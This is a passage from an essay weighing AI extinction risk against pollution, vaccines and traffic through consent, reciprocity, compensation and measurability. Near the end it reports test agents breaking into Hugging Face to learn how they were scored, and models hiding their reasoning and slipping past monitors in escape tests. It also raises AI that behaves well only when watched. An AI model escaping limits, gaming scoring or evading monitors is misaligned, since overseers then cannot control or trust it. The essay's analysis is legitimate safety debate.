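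Most people don't see it that way at first. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a similar question to volunteers, with a catastrophe that killed 80% of people instead of 99%. Only about a quarter thought the step from 80% to 100% was the worse one. The share was about half among people told to consider the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters among those told that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. Many people apparently think of a catastrophe mainly as a number of deaths until someone mentions the future that would be lost.

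The size of the loss depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for another 1,000 years, extinction now would prevent 130 billion births. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then prevent 130,000 births on average, in addition to the 8,000 expected deaths. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, it would prevent 130 million. The one-in-a-million chemical kills the same 8,000 people on average but leaves nearly everyone alive to have children, so in the million-year case the AI system would be thousands of times worse.

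People who are never born because of extinction do not count as deaths, so someone who counts only expected deaths should ignore them. Many people would, because they think a person who is never born doesn't miss anything. Others reply that death is bad largely because it takes away good years of life, and that extinction would also prevent good years of life. Cost-benefit analysts can disagree about this and still agree on ordinary safety rules, since a new filter or speed limit hardly affects whether there will be people in a thousand years.

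Giving more weight to the future can make people either more or less cautious about AI. When Jones did this in the version of his model where AI brings unlimited consumption, with γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%. It rose because he held the birth rate fixed. When people live twice as long and have children at the same rate, the population becomes much larger, and he counts the additional lives as a benefit. If a shortage of land or resources kept the population constant, there would be fewer births and most of this benefit would disappear.

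The future might also contain conscious AI systems. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) warns that someone who adds up the wellbeing of all conscious beings might accept human extinction if a vast number of happy machines took our place. It cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of people working in AI are comfortable with our extinction for roughly this reason, though this is only his impression. Nobody knows whether machines can be happy, but under the same method extinction could count as far worse than 8 billion deaths or, if such machines flourished, as no loss at all.

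## Who benefits, who agrees and who can be compensated

Counting expected deaths shows how much harm an activity does, but not who suffers the harm or who benefits from the activity. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman able to fix it, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the manager must release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of death. Sending in the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to do it because it would be unfair to the repairman. The case would be quite different if the repairman volunteered.

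People may tolerate the risks of pollution, vaccination and traffic partly because those exposed to them also benefit, have some choice, or can expect help if they are hurt. If so, their tolerance supports accepting the risk from AI only where the same is true of AI.

### Risks that people impose on one another

Risks are reciprocal when people impose similar risks on one another and share in the benefits. The legal scholar George Fletcher used this idea in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) to explain when courts make one person pay for injuring another. Two pilots flying near each other both risk a collision, so neither owes the other anything unless one flies carelessly. Someone in a house below doesn't endanger any aircraft, so a pilot who crashes into the house must pay even after taking every care. Fletcher's general rule is that victims deserve compensation for harm from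 a risk that is greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they impose in return.

In an English case from the 1860s, water from a landowner's new reservoir broke into an old mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay, although only the builders had been careless. Fletcher thinks the landowner would not have had to pay in textile country, where many mill owners had reservoirs and each put the others at risk of flooding. He gives a similar explanation for why people must pay for any damage their wild animals do, but not for all the damage their pets do. Most households have pets, children or friends who put the neighbours at some slight risk.

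The rule rests on a principle of equal security, which entitles everyone to as much safety as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else. Fletcher would still let courts permit some one-sided risks, such as flying and blasting, because society may need them. The pilot and the quarry must pay for the damage they cause, and this compensation takes the place of the equal security their victims have lost.

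Fletcher contrasts this with a rule that became influential in the nineteenth century. It requires people to pay compensation only for harm caused by unreasonable risks, meaning those whose harms to society outweigh their benefits, so someone hurt by a useful and well-run factory gets no compensation.

In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) finds no convincing moral reason to care about reciprocity as such. He argues that it matters more how easily each side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from it. Suppose a village doctor owns the only car and drives it to emergencies at night. The villagers don't endanger the doctor in return, but they have little to complain about, because the driving is for their benefit. Slavny seems right about such cases.

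For most people, AI does badly on all these tests. A farmer in Kenya does nothing to endanger AI developers, can't avoid the danger they create and may get little from their products. The risk isn't made reciprocal by the fact that the developers would die in the catastrophe too. Häggström's taxi driver would also die if the jump failed, but the passengers do nothing to endanger the driver. Between rival AI companies the risk is reciprocal, because each endangers the other's staff. Fletcher suggests that even the risks of negligent driving might be reciprocal among negligent drivers. Two reckless companies may therefore have no complaint against each other, though everyone else has a complaint against both.

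Fletcher also allows excuses. A US court excused a taxi driver who jumped from a moving cab to escape a gunman, although the empty cab endangered pedestrians. Another court excused someone who sounded a horn in thick fog to warn a tugboat, which then ran aground, because he didn't know that its captain was listening for a signal to steer by. AI developers sometimes say that competition forces them to continue, but losing customers to a rival is much less serious than being threatened with a gun. A government racing a hostile power might have a better claim. The leading companies can't plead ignorance, because their heads signed a public statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

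### Hansson's fair system of risks

Hansson assumes that everybody has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when that right can be overridden. He rejects the usual answer, that a risk is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh it, because it lets one person's gain justify another person's danger. But requiring every risk to benefit the person it endangers would be too strict. Under that rule, you and a stranger could each stop the other from driving across town, because neither of you benefits from the other's trip.

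The obvious improvement is to let people exchange risks. If everyone may drive, strangers put you in some danger, but you may drive too, and on balance you benefit. Hansson compares this to exchanging apples for apples. People also need to exchange different kinds of risk, like apples for pears. Suppose a local factory pollutes your air to make something you never buy, while a distant factory pollutes other people's air to make something you use. If one of those people buys what your local factory makes, each of you accepts a risk for the other's benefit. Hansson therefore considers allowing any risk that is part of a social system that benefits the person exposed.

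Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in safety and comfort. The system works to everybody's advantage, but the workers gain very little from it. He therefore adds that the system must also be equitable, so that each person gets a fair share of the benefits.

Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it could permit almost any risk if the system is large enough. A factory owner might tell the neighbours that they benefit from modern industry as a whole, even though a cheap filter would protect them without harming industry. In *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, the philosopher Yunmeng Cai (2022) avoids this problem by allowing people to reject a risk when a similar benefit is available with less danger.

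In an earlier talk, *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) complains that economists and risk analysts treat the poor inconsistently. Mainstream economists won't support taking money from a rich person to help a poor one unless the rich person agrees, yet risk analysts will let a rich person's profit justify a danger to a poor one. This is somewhat unfair to risk analysts, since economists also add up different people's gains and losses in cost-benefit analysis. But the complaint fits the situation of someone who lives beside a polluting plant and can't stop its owner from polluting or from keeping the profits.

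An exchange of risks works best when there are many risks, since someone who loses out from one factory may benefit from ten others. Hansson makes a similar point about expected deaths. If compulsory seat belts would cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, they will almost certainly save lives, because chance variations average out over so many accidents. He says this can't happen with a nuclear war, however consistently governments try to minimise expected deaths. The same is true of extinction by AI, since nobody would be alive to benefit from the next risk.

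### Drivers, families and people downwind

The risks drivers impose on one another are close to reciprocal. Drivers endanger pedestrians much more than pedestrians endanger them, although pedestrians also depend on lorries, buses and ambulances. Some countries use compensation to offset this imbalance. Under a French law of 1985, an injured pedestrian can normally claim from the driver's insurer even if the driver did nothing wrong, in line with Fletcher's rule.

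Vaccination does better still on benefit and consent. The person who takes the risk usually gets protection, and families who vaccinate also protect one another's children. Adults can normally refuse a vaccine, and parents can usually refuse one for their child, though in some places they then have trouble getting the child into school. The worst exception is a person paralysed by a poliovirus that spread from somebody else's vaccine, because they did not choose that vaccine and may not have benefited from it.

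Air pollution is the least reciprocal of the three risks. Nearly everyone causes some by using electricity, transport and manufactured goods, but people do not breathe it in proportion to what they consume. Christopher Tessum and colleagues estimated in 2019 that Black Americans were exposed to 56% more fine-particle pollution than their own consumption caused and Hispanic Americans to 63% more, while non-Hispanic white Americans were exposed to 17% less. Qiang Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 22% of the world's deaths from outdoor particles, or 762,000 a year, came from making goods and services for people in another region of the world.

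Dirty air often makes housing cheaper, so the people who live downwind of a factory tend to be those who can least afford to move away. A poor family's decision to take a cheap flat beside a power station shows only that it needed cheap housing, not that it got a fair share of the benefits.

People therefore accept traffic and vaccination at least partly for good reasons, but they often put up with pollution because they cannot stop it. An AI developer who cites pollution as a precedent is choosing the example, of these three, whose victims have the strongest grounds for complaint.

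### Who would gain from AI

AI's benefits already reach many people. By July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, and most of them paid nothing. But access is uneven. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in the richer countries of the global North used generative AI, compared with 14% in the global South.

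Superintelligence might bring far larger benefits. Häggström writes that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, hopes AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. Cures for common diseases could help the poor more than the rich, since the poor fall ill more often. But a cure can take years to reach the people who need it. Effective drug combinations for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, and several years later few of the Africans who needed them were getting them.

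Amodei also expects serious trouble, including lost jobs and a concentration of power. Häggström thinks AI would disrupt every part of the labour market even if nothing worse went wrong. A translator could lose a career and get somewhat better medicine in return, while shareholders became enormously rich. Under Hansson's rule, that would be unfair even if the translator were slightly better off overall. Old people also have more to gain than young people from a treatment for ageing that comes soon.

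Governments could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, and AI might produce enough wealth to make everybody much better off, but for now these are promises. Everyone would face the danger at once but would receive the benefits only as companies and governments chose to distribute them.

Those who make the decision are also few. Häggström notes that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had asked hardly any of the world's 8 billion people before releasing a new model. People can refuse to use AI, much as they can refuse to own a car, but a hostile superintelligence might still kill them, even if they moved to a country without AI companies.

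### A veto or a vote

Doctors may not operate on a competent adult without informed consent, which means the patient understands the risks and agrees to take them. Häggström thinks this rule can't simply be extended to AI, even though it seems wrong for a company to risk people's lives without their agreement. Of the cases philosophers have studied, he considers geoengineering, such as cooling the Earth by altering the atmosphere, the closest to AI because it too would affect nearly everybody.

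If every affected person had a veto, one refusal would stop a project. Hansson points out that you could then forbid a neighbour to drive, the neighbour could forbid you to heat your house with coal, and society would end in stalemate. But he has also argued that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people cannot opt out. Häggström accepts both points and concludes that informed consent, as doctors understand it, is the wrong standard for large engineering projects, since it would have prevented most of the technological progress that made people richer.

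He argues that companies still need democratic approval, which would require elections in which the danger from AI was a central issue and voters understood it. In August 2025, he wrote that neither condition was met. In his later reply to Bostrom, he asked more specifically for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

One objection to requiring democratic approval for AI is that nobody asked the public to approve the steam engine, the car or the internet, and people are mostly glad to have them. If those technologies didn't need approval, it is hard to see why AI should.

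The objection that the public was never asked about earlier technologies is partly wrong. In 1978 Austrians voted very narrowly not to open a nuclear power station that was already built, and Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980. Voters also had a say over many other technologies after the fact. Once they saw what cars and factories did, they elected governments that brought in speed limits, seat belt laws and clean air acts. Having a say this late doesn't help those already dead, but it gives survivors some control, and an extinction would leave no survivors. This seems to be the best reason to ask the public in advance about AI, even though nobody asked in advance about cars.

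Häggström's proposal has practical difficulties. No institution could hold a world vote, and Americans, whose companies lead the industry, are only about 4% of humanity. Children could not vote, although they have the most years to lose. A majority can also treat a minority badly, for instance when a town votes to keep a factory that poisons one street. This problem is less serious for AI than for pollution, because everyone who voted to take the risk would also bear it, though voters might still expect very different benefits.

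Opinion polls give some idea of what people think, though they are a poor substitute for a vote. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it had been shown to be safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The Institute has a strong interest in the subject, and the 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would proceed once the technology was safe.

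Polls by the Pew Research Center, which takes no position on AI policy, also found more worry than enthusiasm. In June 2025, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Across 25 countries that year, a median of 34% were more concerned and 16% more excited, and many people were equally concerned and excited. The questions covered AI in general, so some worried respondents were presumably thinking of jobs or false information rather than extinction.

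None of these surveys included a question about how much risk of death people would accept for a much longer life, which is the trade that Häggström and Bostrom disagree about. The surveys therefore can't show that the public would refuse such a trade, but they also don't support a developer's claim that the public has already agreed to it.

### How the US pays for vaccine injuries

Where people can neither refuse a risk nor vote on it, society can at least compensate those who are hurt. The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program is one of the best-developed schemes for doing this. It is a no-fault scheme, so injured people do not have to show that anybody was careless. They file a petition with a federal court, where officials called special masters consider it. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period within which each injury should appear. Petitioners must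 show that the vaccine caused their injury unless it fits the table.

According to the policy website PolicyRisk, successful petitioners can recover medical expenses, lost earnings, legal fees and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is also $250,000. A tax of 75 cents a dose, or more for vaccines against several diseases, funds these payments, and in return manufacturers have broad protection from lawsuits. Petitioners must normally file within three years of the first symptoms, or two years of a death.

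The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the US vaccine injury compensation programme, counts more than 30,000 petitions since 1988, of which the court has decided 26,670 (HRSA, 2026). About half of those, 13,310, ended in compensation. The total paid is about $5.6 billion, or roughly $420,000 per successful petition. The *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (HRSA, 2025) explains that a payment does not prove the vaccine caused the injury, because the government settles some cases by agreement.

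Between 2006 and 2024, the US distributed more than 5 billion vaccine doses, and 11,050 petitions led to compensation. HRSA puts this at about one person per million doses, but its figures give about two. At $420,000 each, compensation costs a little under a dollar a dose. Everyone who is vaccinated therefore pays a trivial amount to fund large payments to the few who may have been seriously harmed.

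A second US programme, for vaccines and drugs used in emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic, has been much less generous. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, or about 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Only 90 people had received money. Some claims failed because the required medical records never arrived, but such a low approval rate gives people little reassurance.

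Compensating the victims of air pollution is harder, because usually nobody can tell who they are. After its emissions fraud, Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $10 billion on buying back cars and paying their US owners, and $2.7 billion on projects to reduce nitrogen oxides. The owners could prove they had bought the cars, but the families of the 59 people the cars were expected to kill got nothing, because they could not prove that the pollution had caused the deaths.

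### Fifty cents in advance or $500,000 afterwards

Endörfer argues that compensation of this kind is morally required, and that the ex ante view can't explain why. In his example, falling aircraft debris severs the left arm of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. Jeb is one of the ten million people under the flight paths who each faced a one-in-a-million risk, and $500,000 would make up for his loss.

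The airlines could promise $500,000 to anyone the debris injures, or they could give everybody under the flight paths 50 cents now and nothing later. Both policies cost about $5 million, since about ten people will be injured, and both are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. If only people's prospects matter, nobody has a reason to prefer the promise, and everyone would have a reason to prefer an advance payment of a dollar. But it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost an arm to the debris, that he has already been paid his dollar.

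Cai's compensation principle avoids this result. It requires anyone who imposes a risk to guarantee its victims enough compensation to reasonably reduce their harm, and everyone who benefits from the risk to share the cost. Cai regards this as an argument for social insurance. The US vaccine programme largely follows the principle, because the people who get vaccinated pay the tax.

A defender of the ex ante view could say that people would prefer the guarantee because they fear ending up like Jeb or dislike gambling. Endörfer answers that the airlines could offer more money in advance. Nearly anyone would take $10,000 now over a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000. Paying ten million people that much would cost $100 billion, compared with $5 million for the guarantee. The difference looks like an excellent reason to prefer the guarantee, but contractualists don't add up costs across people.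 If enough passengers shared the bill, none of them would have much to complain about.

A stronger reply is that people have a duty to help Jeb once he is injured, whatever they paid him before. Endörfer thinks this creates a dilemma for the ex ante view. If the duty covers only a bandage and a lift to hospital, the view is still callous. If the duty requires help worth $500,000, ex post contractualists can allow air travel too, because with that much help Jeb no longer has a serious complaint. The ex ante view then loses its main advantage of forbidding fewer useful activities.

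The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. It might show that the two views agree about Jeb's arm, but that is no reason to think either is wrong, and they would still disagree about deaths. Endörfer accepts that no payment can compensate a person for dying, so his ex post view allows fatal risks mainly when banning them would cost at least as many lives. He is willing to accept that perhaps flight paths should avoid homes and governments should not set speed limits that are almost certain to kill.

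Money can do little to compensate for a death. The US vaccine compensation programme pays $250,000 for each one, about a fiftieth of the $13 million that US agencies typically count as the benefit of preventing a death. The money goes to the family, not to the person who died.

Endörfer also argues that compensation cannot make every risk acceptable. Suppose a rule let people load five bullets into a six-chamber gun, fire once at a stranger's legs and then compensate the victim in full. Everyone could reasonably reject this rule because it lets people treat others with contempt, however much they pay afterwards.

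### When nobody is left to pay

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it. Insurance moves money from the many people who were lucky to the few who were not, so it can't cover an event that kills everyone. Developers would also never have to pay damages for extinction, so the threat of damages can't deter them from causing it, though it may deter them from causing smaller accidents. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested making AI companies pay extra damages for small accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. That would give developers a reason to be careful, but it would not compensate anybody for being exposed to the risk of extinction.

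Fletcher's rule therefore loses the compensation that made it workable. He can let the pilot fly because the pilot will pay for the house. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* similarly argues that compensation can correct an unfair risk when the harm is reversible. When the harm is irreversible, fairness has to come from precautions taken beforehand, which should leave each person with more to gain than to lose.

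Compensation for extinction can only be paid in advance, and in one way advance payment suits extinction better than it suits falling debris. Refusing to help Jeb is callous because other people are still there and could easily help him. After an extinction, nobody would be left who could help. Endörfer's objection to the ex ante view is therefore a weak objection to advance payments for this risk.

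How much developers would have to pay depends on the size of the risk. At the US rate of $13 per person for a one-in-a-million risk, compensating everyone in the world would cost about $104 billion, which the richest companies and governments could raise. A 1% risk would cost ten thousand times as much, or about $1,000 trillion, which nobody could pay.

Developers could spend less on compensation by paying each person only the minimum they would accept. Someone who lives on $3 a day might accept far less than an American would, so the cheapest plan would be to pay poor people a few dollars each for their consent. Poor people would then bear the same danger as everyone else for the smallest share of the benefits, which Hansson's rule forbids.

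The payment would also have to arrive early enough for people to use it. A pension from AI's future profits would not compensate someone whom the AI killed before the pension began. The benefits people already get from chatbots don't count as payment, because people could keep them without a more dangerous system. If people couldn't refuse the offer, it would be a forced sale. A developer who gave everybody $13 and launched whether or not they accepted would be acting rather like the gunman who shoots people in the legs and compensates them, although the chance of harm would be much lower.

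A large majority could agree to accept the risk of extinction from AI on everyone's behalf, which would be much better than no agreement. Those who voted against it would still face the danger, as people who dislike cars do now. But a person injured by a car can get treatment and compensation, and can campaign for a lower speed limit, which nobody could do after human extinction.

| Case | Who benefits | Choice | Reciprocity | Compensation |
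|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | Users of energy and goods, often far away; people downwind may gain little | Hard to avoid without moving | Partial, since most people pollute but the rich cause more and often breathe less | Rare, because nobody can identify most victims |
| Vaccination | Mainly the recipient, and others through wider immunity | Usually possible to refuse | Strong where most families vaccinate | Special schemes in many countries, though none can make up for a death |
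| Traffic | Nearly everyone, but drivers more than pedestrians | People can drive less but can't avoid roads | Strong among drivers, weak between drivers and pedestrians | Usually through insurance, with the same limit |
| AI extinction risk | Possibly everyone, but developers and investors are likely to gain first | Nobody can opt out, and there has been no vote | Weak, except between rival developers | Impossible afterwards; affordable in advance only if the risk is tiny |

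## Whether the danger can be measured and corrected in time

When a product harms people, the survivors can compensate the victims, count them, find out what harmed them, and change or withdraw the product while most people are still unharmed. Measuring the harm requires many separate cases. If a vaccine harms one child in 10,000, doctors must observe about 30,000 vaccinated children to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and many more to distinguish children harmed by the vaccine from those who would have fallen ill anyway.

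### RotaShield

In August 1998 US regulators licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The vaccine turned out to cause intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the risk at one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants.

Trials were unlikely to reveal that RotaShield could cause bowel blockages. About 7,000 infants received the vaccine before it went on sale. It would have caused roughly one blockage among them, and two or three of them would have had one in their first year anyway. In 27 trials of several rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had a blockage, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. As a precaution, the package insert listed blockage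 as a possible side effect, and officials encouraged doctors to report cases.

*Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) describes how the national reporting system received ten reports of intussusception, a bowel blockage, after the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield between December 1998 and early June 1999. It had received four after other vaccines in the previous eight years. Most of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, usually the first, which suggested that the vaccine was responsible. By 6 July there were 15 reports. On 16 July, less than 11 months after licensing and about seven months after the first report, CDC recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine.

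Two larger studies confirmed the suspicion. One compared 429 infants who had had a blockage with 1,763 who had not, and found the risk 37 times higher than normal three to seven days after the first dose. The other followed 463,277 children and found it 30 times higher. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. Investigators confirmed 98 of the reported cases, and found none among infants vaccinated after 16 July.

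Doctors found the problem quickly because the blockage was distinctive, came soon after vaccination and was fairly common for a vaccine injury. Iskander and colleagues note that harms that develop slowly or affect very few people are much harder to trace.

RotaShield's withdrawal also did harm, because it left poor countries without a rotavirus vaccine for several more years. Rotavirus killed only 20 to 40 American children a year, but it killed about 600,000 children worldwide, or roughly one in every 200 born. A vaccine that prevented just half of those deaths would have saved more than ten children for each blockage it caused, and many of the blockages would not have been fatal. The makers of two replacements each tested their own on more than 60,000 infants, and US regulators licensed the first in 2006.

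### Leaded petrol

Correcting the harm from leaded petrol took most of a century. Companies began adding lead to petrol in 1922 to make engines run better. Warnings came almost at once, when workers at a New Jersey refinery fell ill. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. Manufacturers briefly paused production, then resumed it.

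In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, finds that his prediction had largely come true by 1950.

The harm from lead was much harder to detect than RotaShield's side effect. Lead slightly impairs children's intelligence and raises adults' risk of heart disease, so most victims looked like other struggling pupils or heart patients. Nearly everyone breathed some lead, which left few unexposed people for comparison. Before the 1940s, scientists could not measure the small amounts that cause this harm.

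The oil and lead industries held off government limits on lead in petrol for 50 years. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson drafted the first US rule to limit it on health grounds. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they recall that lead companies paid for most of the research on lead and could stop scientists from publishing it.

EPA finally issued the rule in December 1973. It still lacked conclusive proof that exhaust fumes were poisoning children, but it interpreted the Clean Air Act as allowing precautions without such proof. Opponents had warned that as many as 50 refineries might not survive, but only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to reduce other pollutants, which gave the government another reason to remove it. In the late 1970s,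 nearly four in five young American children had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By the early 1990s, fewer than one in 20 did.

Other countries took longer. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, and that Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021. It cites an estimate that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, about as many as traffic causes.

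Leaded petrol shows that a diffuse risk can go uncorrected for decades despite early warnings, millions of victims and a workable alternative. People did eventually get rid of the fuel, because enough of them were still alive and well to do so.

### What a safe record can show

Nobody can measure the risk of human extinction by waiting for a few cases. The only evidence would be a record of AI systems that did not kill everyone, and such a record proves little. Suppose developers release 35 systems and humanity survives. If each release carried the same independent risk, their record would rule out a risk above about 8% per release with 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million safe releases.

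The releases also differ, because new AI models are usually more capable than old ones. The safety of a chatbot from 2023 is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a system that can run a company or design a virus. And anyone who checks the record will find that humanity survived past releases, however dangerous they were, because nobody could check it after an extinction.

### Expert estimates of extinction risk

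Human extinction has no frequency to measure, so researchers have asked people for their best guesses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 AI researchers gave in 2023, in the largest survey to include a question on extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous answers, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

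| Source | Outcome | Answer | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 1,321 answers to this wording | AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 0% to 100% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Summary gives medians only |
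| Saeri and colleagues, 34 to 163 experts for each type of risk | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm within five years | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk | Sharp disagreement about the worst outcomes |

The outcomes in the table differ greatly. Traffic kills more than a million people every year, so it would count as catastrophic under the Delphi study's definition, and $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's yearly economic output. The highest figure in the Delphi study, 21.5%, is for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. It fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions. Neither figure is an estimate of extinction risk. The 18 probabilities can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several headings.

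The results also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. The survey's organisers argue in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that worried researchers did not distort the result much, since the invitation didn't mention risk and people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% on nearly the same question among people at Harvard University who had chosen to attend an event on the subject and answered before it began. The Delphi experts rated only risks in their own fields, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such studies may be unusually concerned.

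Even the format of a question can change the answer enormously. In 2023, researchers asked the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they asked for a percentage, but about one in 15 million when they asked for odds of one in some number.

AI models can't settle how large the risk is either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the question from Grace and colleagues, but notes that their answers probably reflect published surveys and other training data.

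New evidence may not bring people much closer to agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. The two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points. They looked for questions that would be answered within a few years and might narrow the gap. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. If they were right, a government that waits for experts to agree could act far too late.

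### Warnings on the way to disaster

A more hopeful view is that AI will give plenty of warning before it can kill everyone. In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that any path to extinction by a rogue superintelligence passes through visible "checkpoints", and that people could step in at each one. AI depends on people to mine metals, build chips and run power stations. An AI that killed everybody would soon stop working unless machines could do all this without people, and building such an economy would take years. An AI could also kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build autonomous weapons of that kind.

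The argument gives a good reason to watch for particular developments, but it has two weaknesses. An AI might cause extinction without any plan to survive it, such as by helping a terrorist make a virus. And companies would probably celebrate a fully automated factory or mine as a success, so people might not stop at these checkpoints. The deaths at the New Jersey refinery were a very visible warning about leaded petrol, but the industry resumed production.

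Many forecasters expect AI to cause a disaster smaller than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. Some forecasters thought such events would lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers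 intend. In one respect this went better than RotaShield, because OpenAI found the problem before release.

Incidents in which AI agents have escaped their limits or deceived people are useful in the way near misses are in aviation, because engineers can study how they happened. Aviation experts can also use records of real crashes to estimate how often a near miss turns into a disaster, but nobody has comparable evidence about how often an AI that escapes its limits would go on to kill everyone.

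Warning signs may also become harder to see. Developers partly rely on reading a model's written reasoning to find them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They can also better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told models to escape weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The Institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

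Scientists learned to measure ever smaller amounts of lead. With AI, the best instrument for measuring the danger is becoming less reliable while the systems become more powerful. A system with dangerous goals could also have a reason to behave well when it is being watched, a problem that did not arise with lead.

### The AstraZeneca pauses

If the danger can't be measured in time, governments could act without measuring it. The precautionary principle in international environmental law holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this principle and the human right to life already oblige governments to regulate AI's extinction risk. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires.

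Precautions can also kill people. Denmark stopped using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on 11 March 2021 after reports of unusual blood clots, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. Three days later the European Medicines Agency said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of the countries soon resumed using it.

The clots were real, and by 22 March Europe's regulators had reviewed 18 fatal cases among about 25 million vaccinated people, or one in 1.4 million, though some cases had probably gone unreported. COVID-19 was a far greater danger to old people. It was killing about 400 Italians a day, most of them over 70, so an unvaccinated Italian over 70 had roughly a one in 30,000 chance of dying of it each day. If the vaccine prevented 80% of those deaths, a four-day delay raised such a person's risk of death by about one in 10,000, more than 100 times the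 reported risk of dying from clots.

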